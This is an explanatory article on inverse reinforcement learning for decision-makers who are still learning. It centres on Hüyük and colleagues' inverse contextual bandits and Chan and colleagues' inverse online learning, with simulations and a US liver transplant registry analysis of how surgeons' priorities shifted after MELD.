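# Inverse reinforcement learning for decision-makers who are still learning: the work of Mihaela van der Schaar's lab

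## The assumption that the observed agent has finished learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a doctor, a driver or a computer program. An observer has a record of the situations the agent met and the actions it took, and looks for a reward function that would explain those actions. A reward function gives situations and actions a numerical score. Economists have long worked on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

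Most IRL methods assume that the agent has finished learning by the time the record begins. Mihaela van der Schaar's lab at the University of Cambridge dropped that assumption in two papers. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) set out to reconstruct how a decision-maker's beliefs develop over time. Alex Chan, Alicia Curth and van der Schaar took up a related problem the same year in *Inverse Online Learning*. Both papers use records of liver transplants. When behaviour changes, it is hard to tell whether the agent's knowledge or its goals have changed. For example, surgeons who begin to give livers to sicker patients may have learned that those patients gain most from a transplant, or they may have come to care more about urgency and less about the queue.

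### From behaviour to reward

The usual setting for IRL is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. IRL instead infers the reward function from the policy. In the classic version, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the observer looks for the reward function under which the observed policy comes closest to optimal.

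People do not always take the best action, so most modern methods assume Boltzmann choice instead. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent then picks a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and σ sets the amount of randomness. If one action's value exceeds another's by σ, the agent picks it about 2.7 times as often. As σ shrinks towards zero, the agent almost always takes the best action. Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formula by a different route. Their agent always takes the action it likes best, but some of what it likes is invisible to the observer, and so its choices look random from outside.

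Even a perfect record of behaviour does not determine the reward. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour. Boltzmann choice rules out that reward, since an agent with nothing to gain would choose uniformly at random, but many other rewards still fit. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state does not change the choice probabilities, because the number cancels in the formula. Doubling both σ and all the values does not change them either. In sequential problems, an observer can also add f(s) − γE[f(s′)] to the reward for any function f of the state, where s′ is the next state; this "shaping" does not change the optimal policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still starts from the premise that IRL cannot recover the exact reward.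 In practice IRL recovers a family of rewards, and the observer needs further assumptions to choose among them.

### What the standard method takes for granted

Three of those further assumptions matter here. First, the agent knows its environment, either because someone has told it the rules or because it practised beforehand in an unscored phase. Second, it acts near-optimally given that knowledge. Third, its policy is stationary, meaning that the same situation leads to the same action probabilities throughout the record. All three may hold for an expert at a settled task, but they do not all hold for a medical profession over twenty-five years.

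A small example shows the problem. Suppose a committee repeatedly chooses between two patients based on severity of illness and time on the waiting list, using Boltzmann choice with σ = 1. In the early period it puts a weight of 0 on severity and 2 on waiting time, and in the late period 2 on severity and 0 on waiting time. When two patients differ only by one unit of waiting time, the early committee picks the one who has waited longer with probability e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, while the late committee picks each with probability 50%. When they differ only by one unit of severity, the early committee picks each with probability 50%, while the late committee picks the sicker patient with probability 88%.

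An observer who pools equal amounts of data from the two periods finds a 69% preference in both kinds of case. This corresponds to a weight of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8, on both severity and waiting time, which matches the committee's weights in neither period. If one patient is one unit sicker and another has waited one unit longer, the pooled weights give each an even chance of being chosen. But the early committee would have chosen the longer-waiting patient 88% of the time, and the late committee would have chosen the sicker one 88% of the time.

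Fitting the two periods separately corrects the estimated weights but doesn't explain why they changed. Suppose the committee gives a weight g to each year of life it expects to save, and believes that one more unit of severity adds b years to what a patient gains from a transplant. We can infer only the product g × b from its choices. If the weight on severity rises from 0 to 2, the committee could have cared about life-years all along (g = 1) and raised b from 0 to 2 as it learned, or it could have always believed b = 2 and raised g from 0 to 1.

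### Contextual bandits, and two things to recover

Hüyük and colleagues use the contextual bandit, a simpler setting than the full Markov decision process. In each round the agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. The action doesn't affect later contexts, so the only reason to pick one that looks worse now is to learn more about it. Liver allocation fits this setting fairly well. When an organ arrives, the context is the features of the organ and of each waiting patient, and the action is the choice of recipient. Hüyük and colleagues argue that newly arriving organs depend little on earlier allocations. The waiting list fits less well, since a patient passed over this week may still be waiting, in worse health, next week.

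In Hüyük and colleagues' main model, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features. The weights, ρ_env, are the true reward parameter. The agent does not know them at first, but it holds beliefs about them that it revises as rewards come in. The sequence of these beliefs, from β_1 to β_T, is its belief trajectory. An observer can try to recover ρ_env, to learn what the agent ought to pursue, or the belief trajectory, to learn what the agent appears to pursue at each moment. They call the first aim prescriptive and the second descriptive. An engineer who wants a robot to outdo its human teacher needs only ρ_env, but a health authority that wants to know whether and when surgeons took up a new guideline needs the trajectory.

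### Learning from a learner, up to mid-2021

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, note that Stuart Russell asked, when he stated the problem in 1998, whether one could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Researchers took up the question in earnest only twenty years later. They were attracted by the extra information a learner provides by making mistakes and abandoning them, since a finished expert shows only what to do.

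Jacq and colleagues imagine someone who watches a friend learn an unfamiliar board game and works out the aim of the game from the way the friend's play improves. Their learner follows a fixed recipe, soft policy improvement. It works out the value Q(s, a) of each action under its current policy π₁, then switches to a new policy π₂ that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α plays the part of σ above. The observer runs the recipe backwards. The logarithm of the new policy gives back the old policy's values, and a correction for the distance between the two policies turns values into rewards:

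r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)].

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the expectation is over the next state. The recovered reward matches the true reward up to shaping, so it has the same best policy. In a small grid world, one improvement raised the learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72, and an observer who knew both policies exactly recovered a reward that led to the maximum score, 5.68. When the observer had only samples of the learner's actions, it scored 4.68, compared with 4.18 for a learner that used the algorithm the observer assumed. When the learner used Q-learning instead, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the spread between runs.

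The method thus tolerates some error about how the agent learns, but it needs an agent that keeps improving and a record that the observer can divide into successive policies. It also loses most of its usefulness in a contextual bandit, where, as Hüyük and colleagues note, soft policy improvement amounts to assuming that the agent's choices become less random over time, which rules out an agent that steadily shifts its attention from one feature to another. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), took the same general approach but assumed a different learning rule. Their observer looks for the reward weights that best explain each update of the learner's policy parameters.

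T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, needs no model of how the agent learns. It needs only a ranking of demonstrations from worse to better, and it fits a reward function that gives the better ones higher totals. Because the reward has to account for the direction of improvement, it can favour behaviour better than any demonstrated. When nobody has ranked the demonstrations, their order in time can serve as the ranking, on the assumption that later behaviour is better. Hüyük and colleagues explain why this approach goes wrong with transplants. If the patients who arrive in later years are sicker, outcomes may get worse while allocation gets better, and T-REX cannot tell the two changes apart.

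Two other groups studied the plain multi-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with no context. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a robot that has to help a person who is still learning which options are rewarding. The robot sees the person's choices but not the rewards. If it has a model of how the person learns, it can help, because it can infer something about the rewards from the choices. For example, someone who repeats an option after every win and switches after every loss reveals each result. People who do better on their own are not always easier to help, since their choices may reveal less.

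Guo and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in June 2021, asked how precisely an observer could estimate the value of every option from a single run of choices. Optimal behaviour is nearly useless for this, because it shows that the other options are worse but not by how much. Choices made while the demonstrator is still exploring can show the size of the difference. In one example, the demonstrator tries each remaining option in turn and drops one when its average reward trails the leader's by more than twice a margin of error, which shrinks as trials accumulate. An observer who knows this rule can compute the margin at any moment, and can therefore estimate how far an option trails the best one from the time at which it was dropped. By the paper's formula, in a run of 10,000 rounds with little built-in exploration, an option dropped after 200 trials trails by roughly 0.6 on a scale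 from 0 to 1, and one dropped after 2,000 trials by roughly 0.2. The estimate depends on knowing the demonstrator's algorithm. It also fails for an agent that tries everything at random for a fixed period and then commits to a favourite, because the length of that period does not depend on the rewards.

All these methods look for one reward function behind the whole record. Amarildo Likmeta and colleagues (2021) instead search the record for change points, where behaviour seems to shift, and run IRL separately on each interval between them. This produces a sequence of rewards, which comes closest to the history an auditor would want. But each reward is estimated only from its own interval's data, so the estimates get noisier as the intervals get shorter. The method can also represent a gradual change only as a series of jumps. Within each interval, it keeps all the old assumptions, including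 that the agent acts near-optimally for its current reward.

These methods therefore assume in advance whether the agent's knowledge or its goals changed. Jacq and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, hold the reward fixed and attribute every change in behavior to learning, whereas change-point IRL takes the agent's competence as given and attributes every change to the reward. Applied to the committee above, change-point IRL would infer that the committee had stopped caring about the queue, even if the only change was that its members had read a study.

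### The lab's programme and its test case

Van der Schaar's group came to the problem from medicine, where it aimed to describe what clinicians do rather than build a machine that copies them. The group calls this work "quantitative epistemology". The abstract for the lab's *Aviva-Cambridge Mathematics of Information Workshop invited talk* (2021) defines the term as machine learning for "understanding, supporting, and improving human decision-making". The topics it lists are how people acquire information, what they attend to, how to represent their beliefs, and how they turn knowledge into action.

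Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar proposed a general framework in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023, first presented at a conference in 2021). Earlier work mostly treated the demonstrator as close to ideal. In their framework, the investigator fixes some parts of the decision-maker as a standard, such as the goal, and estimates others from behaviour, such as biased beliefs or a limited capacity to deliberate. The investigator's choice of which parts to fix determines whether an odd action counts as a mistake or a preference.

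In a second paper from the group, *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020), the investigator fixes the doctor's beliefs and describes the doctor's reward as a weighted sum of predicted outcomes. For a cancer treatment, let U be the tumour's volume and Z the side effects at the next visit. The reward for an action is then w_u × E[U] + w_z × E[Z], where the expectations are the outcomes predicted for this patient, given the history so far, if the doctor took that action. Both weights are normally negative. A doctor treats aggressively if |w_u| exceeds |w_z| and holds back if it is smaller. The method guesses the weights, computes the best policy for them, compares the outcomes that policy would accumulate with those the doctor's own policy accumulated, and adjusts the weights. It needs only existing records, provided they contain everything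 that influenced both treatment and outcome.

The predicted outcomes, however, come from the investigator's model, not from the doctor's beliefs. Bica and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume doctors compute these quantities, but they do assume a stationary policy. Suppose treatment shrinks a tumour by 2 units and causes 1 unit of side effects, and a doctor who minds both equally believes that it shrinks the tumour by only half a unit. The doctor declines to treat. An observer who uses the true figure of 2 must conclude that the doctor minds side effects more than twice as much as tumour growth, and so mistakes a false belief for a preference. If the doctor later learns the true figure and starts to treat, the observer will wrongly infer that the doctor's preferences have changed.

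To study change over time the lab needed a long record of real decisions with known events in it, and it found one in the registry of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which covers liver transplants in the United States. The extract that Hüyük and colleagues used runs from 1995 to 4 December 2020 and holds 308,912 patients who were waiting for a liver or had received one. In the early years, time on the waiting list was the main factor in deciding who came first. In 2002 the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, took over. It scores severity from three blood tests:

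9.57 ln(creatinine) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin),

plus a constant that does not affect the order of patients. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear. Because of the logarithms, doubling a value adds a fixed number of points: 7.8 for INR, 6.6 for creatinine and 2.6 for bilirubin.

A method that isn't given this history should still find that INR and creatinine gain weight after 2002, so the lab can check its results against the history. This tests when behaviour changed more than why, since a surgeon can follow a new rule without learning anything or wanting anything different. The check is complicated by MELD exception points, which can move patients up the list if they have conditions whose danger the blood tests miss, such as liver cancer. The use of exceptions grew over the years,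 weakening the link between blood tests and priority, until an official cap limited them in 2015. For liver cancer, the cap was a score of 34.

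## Inverse contextual bandits, 2021 to 2022

Hüyük and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in July 2021 and published the final one at the International Conference on Machine Learning a year later. In the first abstract, clinicians constantly adjust their "priorities", while in the final one they fine-tune their "knowledge". The model has only one set of weights for both. A surgeon's weight on severity therefore mixes the surgeon's values and beliefs, like the product g × b in the committee example.

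### What the observer has to work with

The observer sees the contexts, x_1 to x_T, and the agent's action in each, a_1 to a_T, but not the rewards or the agent's beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues define inverse contextual bandits (ICB) as the problem of inferring the true reward parameter ρ_env and the belief trajectory β_1 to β_T from the contexts and actions alone.

In their model, the agent begins each round by drawing a set of weights, ρ_t, at random from its current belief. It picks an option that looks good under those weights, receives a reward that depends on ρ_env and on chance, and revises its belief. Drawing the weights at random, a strategy known as posterior sampling, makes the agent explore. If it is unsure whether a feature matters, it will sometimes act as if the feature matters a lot and learn from the reward whether it does.

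A reward in this model is internal to the agent and reflects how the agent rates a result, so an observer could not look it up, even in a file that recorded how long each patient lived. This makes ICB harder than inferring what a doctor believes about a single patient. If a doctor diagnoses an infection from blood tests, an observer can read the same tests and retrace the reasoning. In ICB, the observer never sees the evidence that changed the agent's mind. Guo and colleagues also worked without rewards, but they did not try to recover how the agent's beliefs changed over time.

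### A learner that follows Bayes' rule

The first of the paper's two algorithms, Bayesian ICB (B-ICB), assumes that the agent learns by Bayes' rule. The average reward of option a is the weighted sum ρ_env · x[a], and individual rewards scatter around that average with variance σ². The agent's belief about the weights is a normal distribution with mean μ_t and covariance Σ_t, which measures how unsure the agent is. If the agent picks an option with features x and receives a reward r, its new belief has

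Σ_{t+1} = (Σ_t⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ²)⁻¹ and μ_{t+1} = Σ_{t+1}(Σ_t⁻¹μ_t + rx/σ²).

The agent makes Boltzmann choices, picking each option with probability proportional to exp(α ρ_t · x[a]). A larger α means less randomness. (In the earlier Boltzmann formula σ set the randomness, and α here is one divided by that number; σ² now stands for the noise in the rewards.)

In a simple example, an agent's belief about the weight of a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The agent picks an option whose feature equals 1 and receives a reward of 2, so the variance of its belief falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and the mean rises to 1/2 × (0 + 2) = 1. If the agent acts on its mean belief with α = 2, its probability of choosing an option with feature 1 over one with feature 0 rises from 50% before the reward to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, after it. An agent that draws its weight at random from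 the updated belief, as B-ICB assumes, would pick the option with feature 1 about 82% of the time, because some of the draws are near or below zero.

If a second reward of 2 follows, the mean rises only to 4/3 and the chance of choosing the first option to 94%. A Bayesian learner of this kind revises its beliefs quickly at first and more slowly as evidence builds up. The observer sees only that the agent has started to prefer options with the feature, not the rewards that led to this.

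To infer the rest, the observer writes down the probability of a complete history, including the parts nobody recorded. Apart from a factor for the arrival of contexts, it is

P(ρ_env, β_1) × Π_t P(ρ_t | β_t) P(a_t | x_t, ρ_t) P(r_t | ρ_env, x_t, a_t).

For each round, the product has one term for the weights the agent drew, one for the action it took and one for the reward it received. It needs no terms for the beliefs after the first, because Bayes' rule determines them from the starting belief, the record and the rewards.

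The algorithm starts with a guess at ρ_env and the agent's first belief, then repeats two steps. In the first, it randomly samples the rewards and weights missing from the history. Given the weights, the rewards follow a normal distribution, so the algorithm can sample them exactly. Given the rewards, it draws two candidate sets of weights for each round from the agent's belief at that time, and chooses between them according to how well each explains the agent's action. It alternates between sampling rewards and weights to produce 1,000 plausible histories. In the second step, it adjusts ρ_env and the first belief slightly to make those histories more probable. Hüyük and colleagues repeated the two steps 100 times.

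In the one-feature example, suppose the agent keeps choosing the option with the feature after its first try. This behaviour is more likely after a first reward of 2 than after one of −2, so most of the sampled histories contain a high first reward. High rewards are more likely if the true weight is high, so the estimate of ρ_env goes up. The estimate can exceed any weight the agent has acted on so far, which is how B-ICB can recover a goal that the agent has not yet learned to pursue well. But B-ICB treats ρ_env as fixed, so it must attribute every lasting change in behaviour to learning.

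### Beliefs without a learning rule

The second algorithm, nonparametric Bayesian ICB (NB-ICB), drops Bayes' rule as a model of the agent. It treats the belief trajectory as a random walk, in which each belief equals the one before plus a small random step:

β_{t+1} = β_t + δ_t, where δ_t is normal with mean 0 and covariance Σ_B.

As before, the agent acts on weights drawn around its current belief. The algorithm alternates between sampling those weights given the beliefs and sampling the whole belief trajectory given the weights. A larger Σ_B lets beliefs change faster. With the value Hüyük and colleagues chose, the random walk typically moves a weight by about 0.007 from one decision to the next and by about 0.16 over 500 decisions. Strong evidence in the choices can move the estimate further.

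NB-ICB does not estimate ρ_env because it includes no rewards, so nothing in it connects the agent's beliefs to a true reward. A "belief" is the set of weights that best explains the choices around a given time, and the random walk would fit a surgeon whose goals had changed just as well as one who had read a new study.

### Tests on simulated agents

Real records do not contain anyone's beliefs, so Hüyük and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated agents. They sampled 500 organ arrivals from the transplant registry and two patients for each, and let a program choose the recipient. They set ρ_env by regressing the survival times of real transplant recipients on eight features. There were seven kinds of agent:

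- The stationary agent knows ρ_env from the start.
- The sampling agent learns exactly as B-ICB assumes.
- The optimistic agent learns by the same rule, but favours options whose value is uncertain.
- The greedy agent also learns by that rule, but acts on its mean belief and doesn't explore.
- The stepping agent weighs all features equally until halfway through, then switches to ρ_env at once.
- The linear agent moves steadily from equal weights to ρ_env.
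- The regressing agent reaches ρ_env halfway through and then gradually returns to equal weights.

The error of a belief estimate is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual weights, averaged over all rounds. The table gives the mean over five runs. Bayesian IRL fits one set of weights to the whole record, while change-point IRL here divides the record into five intervals. The "equal weights" column shows the error from assuming that the agent always weighs every feature equally.

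| Agent | Equal weights | Bayesian IRL | Change-point IRL | B-ICB | NB-ICB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.272 | **0.120** | 0.201 |
| Sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.334 | **0.140** | 0.178 |
| Optimistic | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.280 | **0.121** | 0.152 |
| Greedy | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.277 | **0.120** | 0.149 |
| Stepping | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.294 | 0.234 | **0.150** |
| Linear | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.282 | 0.153 | **0.134** |
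| Regressing | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.278 | 0.147 | **0.140** |

B-ICB does best on the stationary agent and the three that learn by Bayes' rule, and NB-ICB does best on the other three. For the stepping agent, B-ICB barely improves on equal weights, as expected, since it models a learner whose beliefs change less and less over time. The methods are nearly tied on the regressing agent, with errors of 0.140 for NB-ICB, 0.147 for B-ICB and 0.154 for ordinary Bayesian IRL, and standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

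Some of the larger gaps are also uncertain. Bayesian IRL has twice the error of B-ICB on the stationary agent, even though that agent satisfies every assumption of Bayesian IRL. But the standard error for Bayesian IRL is 0.24, nearly as large as its mean error, so one bad run may account for most of the difference. In a further test, Hüyük and colleagues replaced age, INR and weight difference in the agents' rewards with their squares, while every algorithm still assumed a reward linear in the original features. Bayesian IRL then had an error of only 0.125 on the stationary agent and beat both versions of ICB, though one version of ICB was still the most accurate for each of the six other agents. B-ICB also had an advantage in all these tests because it used the same α as the simulated agents and the same σ as the sampling agent, values that nobody could supply for a real surgeon.

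Splitting the record into ten equal intervals does worse than ignoring the change altogether, because the eight weights for each interval are estimated from only 50 of the 500 decisions, with no information from neighbouring intervals. For the linear agent this gives an error of 0.386, compared with 0.165 for a single fit. Fitting every decision separately raises the error above 1.1 for all seven agents. Both versions of ICB link each belief to the previous one, so a choice in one round also helps to estimate the weights in nearby rounds.

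B-ICB also had the lowest error in estimating ρ_env for every agent, from 0.121 for the stationary agent to 0.246 for the regressing one, where Bayesian IRL came close again at 0.251. T-REX had errors between 1.43 and 1.48, about three times the error from assuming equal weights (0.477). It treats later choices as better than earlier ones, although the agent's policy doesn't influence which patients arrive next. In an earlier version, Hüyük and colleagues add that this flaw would matter less where good actions lead to better situations later. The flaw is clearest for the stationary agent, whose choices don't improve at all, so their order carries no information about the reward.

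Hüyük and colleagues also simulated 2,500 decisions in which the rules changed suddenly. Clinicians went by waiting time alone for the first third, followed the MELD formula perfectly for the second, and then returned to waiting time. NB-ICB had an error of 0.308 and change-point IRL with five intervals had an error of 0.310, with standard errors of about 0.03. NB-ICB performed about as well even though it assumes gradual change and change-point IRL is built for abrupt jumps. Splitting the record into ten equal intervals worked much better here than in the other simulations, with an error of 0.422 compared with 1.158 for a single fit, because each interval now had 250 choices for only four weights and the change was too large to ignore.

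Better estimates of an agent's beliefs did not always give better predictions of its behaviour. For the sampling agent, B-ICB had a lower belief error than Bayesian IRL (0.140 versus 0.206), but the mean KL divergence between predicted and actual choice probabilities was nearly the same (0.024 versus 0.025). So two accounts of an agent's priorities can differ noticeably while predicting its choices about equally well. The researchers could check which account was right because they had simulated the agents, but with a real record they would have only the choices.

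B-ICB did less well in an outside comparison. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *IBCB*, studied learners that update only after a batch of 1,000 decisions, as a recommendation system might. One of their scores measures how often a learner trained on the inferred rewards makes the same choice as one trained on the true rewards. On film-rating data, with a learner that favours uncertain options, B-ICB scored 0.746, Bayesian IRL 0.830 and their own method 0.870. B-ICB took 147 seconds to train, compared with 44 for Bayesian IRL and 15 for their method. It also did worse than Bayesian IRL in most of their other comparisons. B-ICB was at a disadvantage in these tests because it assumes an update after every decision, and because Xu and colleagues had to give it only a sample of the data to keep the running time manageable. But hospitals and transplant networks also tend to revise their rules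 occasionally and then apply them to many patients, so B-ICB's assumption could be a problem there too.

### Twenty-five years of liver transplants

For the registry study, Hüyük and colleagues used NB-ICB. They first removed patients who never received a transplant, patients who were under 18 or had a donor under 18, and patients with missing data, leaving 31,059 of 308,912. They then sampled 2,500 organ arrivals at random and compared each recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time. The eight features were blood-type mismatch, age, creatinine, dialysis, INR, life support, bilirubin, and the difference in weight between donor and patient. They measured a feature's importance as the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all eight weights.

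In 2000, INR and creatinine were the least important features. Their importance rose considerably during the 2000s, fell towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. The algorithm had no information about policy, but the timing of these changes fits the policy history well. The first rise followed the introduction of MELD in 2002. The growing use of exception points could explain the fall, and the 2015 cap on those points could explain the second rise. Bilirubin fits less well, since it had been part of MELD from the start but did not become more important until about 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller coefficient in the formula may have hidden its effect until later years, when patients were generally much sicker.

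This is encouraging, but nobody can check the estimated beliefs against the true ones, as they could in a simulation. Hüyük and colleagues explain that they also could not hold back part of the record as a test, because leaving out decisions would distort the trajectory they were trying to estimate. The main evidence is therefore the agreement with known events, and several features of the analysis weaken it.

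The eight features include neither waiting time nor exception points, so the study can't show whether surgeons gave less weight to the queue. Nor can it separate exceptions from other reasons why INR and creatinine lost importance. Importance is also measured in shares that sum to one, so INR's share can fall because surgeons start paying more attention to life support, even if they care about INR as much as before.

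A constant rule could also look like a changing one. In MELD, an increase in INR from 1 to 2 adds 7.8 points, but an increase from 3 to 4 adds 3.2. If the analysis used INR rather than its logarithm, a linear model would give it a smaller weight in years with sicker patients, even if everyone followed the same formula throughout. Hüyük and colleagues say that patients became sicker, so this could explain part of the fall.

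From their description, the researchers appear to have drawn the two comparison patients from the filtered data. If so, every passed-over patient in the analysis received a liver at some other time, and the analysis excludes people who died waiting or who left the list because they had recovered. Excluding the deaths makes the passed-over patients look healthier than they were, but excluding the recoveries makes them look sicker, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased. Some comparison patients may also not have been real alternatives, since geography limited who could receive a given liver.

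Even if the estimated weights are right, they don't show that surgeons learned anything, since surgeons may just have been complying with MELD. In the simulation of a sudden rule change, clinicians simply follow MELD and then stop, yet NB-ICB still represents their behaviour as a change in beliefs. The registry analysis also uses no outcomes from which surgeons might have learned. Hüyük and colleagues deliberately left out survival and death because including them would have required strong assumptions about how each result affects a surgeon's beliefs. That is a reasonable choice for describing allocation practice, but it means the registry analysis gives little support for the word "knowledge" in the abstract.

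Hüyük and colleagues accept much of this. They write that ICB "does not claim to identify the real intentions of an agent" and describes only how the agent is effectively behaving. They also say that users must fix their hypotheses, including the dates of any policy changes, before running the analysis. Searching for trends and then explaining them, they write, "would not be valid use of the method". By that standard, the rise of INR and creatinine after 2002 is the best of the registry results, because anyone who knew about MELD would have predicted it. The explanations for the fall and for bilirubin are weaker, because Hüyük and colleagues present the trends first and then look for events to match them.

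They propose using ICB to check whether a guideline has changed how doctors make decisions. In their example, a health authority issues a guideline to make doctors rely on features A and B instead of C. ICB then shows that A gained importance and B did not, and the authority revises the guideline. For this purpose, the authority doesn't need to know whether doctors were persuaded or merely complied. Bilirubin may be a real example. If surgeons had simply followed the formula, bilirubin's importance should have risen in 2002 along with that of INR and creatinine, so the six-year delay is either an error in the estimate or something the transplant network would want to know about.

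## Inverse online learning, 2022

Hüyük and colleagues inferred surgeons' beliefs without using patient outcomes. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) included outcomes in *Inverse Online Learning*. Each entry in their data has a context, a yes-or-no action and the outcome that followed. From these entries, they try to infer how the agent's opinion of its own actions changed as the outcomes came in. They call the problem inverse online learning (IOL) because "online learning" is the usual name for learning from examples that arrive one at a time.

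### From true effects to perceived effects

IOL takes the idea of potential outcomes from statistics. Every case has two: Y(1), the outcome if the agent acts, and Y(0), the outcome if it doesn't. If a patient would live nine years with a liver and two without it, the treatment effect of accepting the liver is seven years. Nobody ever sees both numbers for the same patient, so researchers estimate an average effect for patients with the same features x:

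τ(x) = E[Y(1) | x] − E[Y(0) | x].

An agent that knew this function would act whenever it was positive. Chan and colleagues replace it with the perceived treatment effect, which is the difference the agent expects at time t, given its experience so far. The agent acts when it thinks acting gives the better outcome. Its view may stay wrong however long it learns, because its picture of the world is too simple or because it uses its experience badly. For example, psychologists have found that people starting a task give too much weight to rare events, and later neglect them if none has occurred.

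Inverse online learning (IOL) assumes that the doctor wants the best outcome and infers what effects the doctor believes each treatment has. The lab's earlier work on "what-if" explanations instead inferred what the doctor wanted, assuming that the doctor knew the true effects.

### Three assumptions

Chan and colleagues call their assumptions mutual observability, perceived optimality and continual adaptation. Mutual observability means that the record contains exactly the information the agent had when it chose. Perceived optimality means that the agent takes the action it thinks will have the best outcome or, if its choices are partly random, is more likely to act the larger it thinks the effect will be. Continual adaptation means only that the policy may change with experience, so an agent whose policy never changes also satisfies it.

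They call mutual observability and perceived optimality "generally unverifiable in practice", but argue that nobody could learn anything meaningful about a changing policy without these assumptions. If the doctor had seen something the observer had not, the observer could not describe the decision accurately. They argue that a clinician who violated perceived optimality would be deliberately choosing the treatment with the worse expected outcome, which would imply "malicious intent".

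That is too strong because, as they say in their next sentence, the assumption also excludes agents that accept worse outcomes in order to learn, such as a surgeon who tries out a new technique. Agents may also accept worse outcomes for other innocent reasons. The outcome in their main study is survival time, but a patient may prefer a shorter life to a major operation, and they note that clinicians consult patients about liver offers. A hospital may also turn down a liver because of the cost, or because no operating theatre is free.

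Some refusals involve no judgement about the individual patient. Researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center and Emory University examined 14 million kidney offers and found that centres decline some automatically under their minimum acceptance criteria. They concluded that many patients would probably have been better off if their centre had accepted an offer, but a badly chosen cut-off can explain that without malice. In *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making*, another study from van der Schaar's group, Qin, Imrie and colleagues write that the drivers of real clinical decisions are not yet well understood. If so, it seems hard to rule out all of them but one.

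If the assumption of perceived optimality fails, IOL will attribute changes in behaviour to learning even when they have other causes. For example, a centre that starts refusing more livers because operating theatre time has become scarce will appear to have lost confidence in transplants.

### How the model works

The model represents everything the agent has learned so far as a memory, M_t, which is a list of numbers that the observer never sees. A neural network takes the previous memory and the previous context, action and outcome, and produces a normal distribution for the new memory. A second network decodes the memory into weights ω_t, one for each feature. The perceived effect for the current case is the weighted sum τ̃_t = ω_t · x_t, and the agent acts with probability

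1 / (1 + exp(−α(τ̃_t − β))).

As in ICB, a larger α means less randomness. β stood for a belief in ICB, but here it is a threshold, and the agent is more likely than not to act once the perceived effect exceeds it. When β is zero, this is the Boltzmann formula for two actions.

Suppose a patient has a severity of 2 and the donor liver has a risk score of 0.5. The centre's weights are 0.5 for severity and −1 for risk, so the perceived effect of accepting is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With α = 2 and β = 0, the centre accepts with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. It refuses, the patient dies, and the memory changes, which raises the weight on severity to 0.8. For the next patient with the same features, the perceived effect is 1.1 and the probability of acceptance is 0.90. For a milder patient, with a severity of 0.5, the same change raises the probability only from 0.38 to 0.45.

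The memory network is not given the current case. If it were, it could produce a new set of weights for every patient, and the weights would no longer describe a general view of which patients benefit. Chan and colleagues keep the perceived effect linear for a similar reason, and because they doubt that doctors weigh squares and products of features in their heads.

In the full model, the agent has one set of weights for the outcome if it acts and another for the outcome if it doesn't. Only the difference between them affects its choices, so Chan and colleagues set the weights for not acting to zero. As a result, the model cannot show whether a centre has come to expect better outcomes from transplants or worse outcomes from waiting.

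To train the networks, one would ideally find the settings that make the recorded actions most probable. This would mean averaging over every memory the agent might have had at every step, which is too much to compute. Chan and colleagues instead train a helper network that reads the record backwards and guesses the memories with hindsight. They then maximise a score with two parts:

E[log P(actions | guessed memories)] − Σ_t KL(helper's guess for M_t ‖ memory network's prediction for M_t).

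The first part is high when the guessed memories explain the actions well. The second penalizes guesses that differ from what the memory network would have predicted from the past alone. The score can never exceed the log-probability of the recorded actions, which is the real target, so raising the score raises a lower bound on it, called the "variational bound". The penalty also trains the memory network to model how the agent learns, since the network can reduce the penalty by predicting how each new outcome will change the memory. Finally, the penalty discourages the helper, which receives the current and later choices as input, from simply encoding those choices in the guessed memories.

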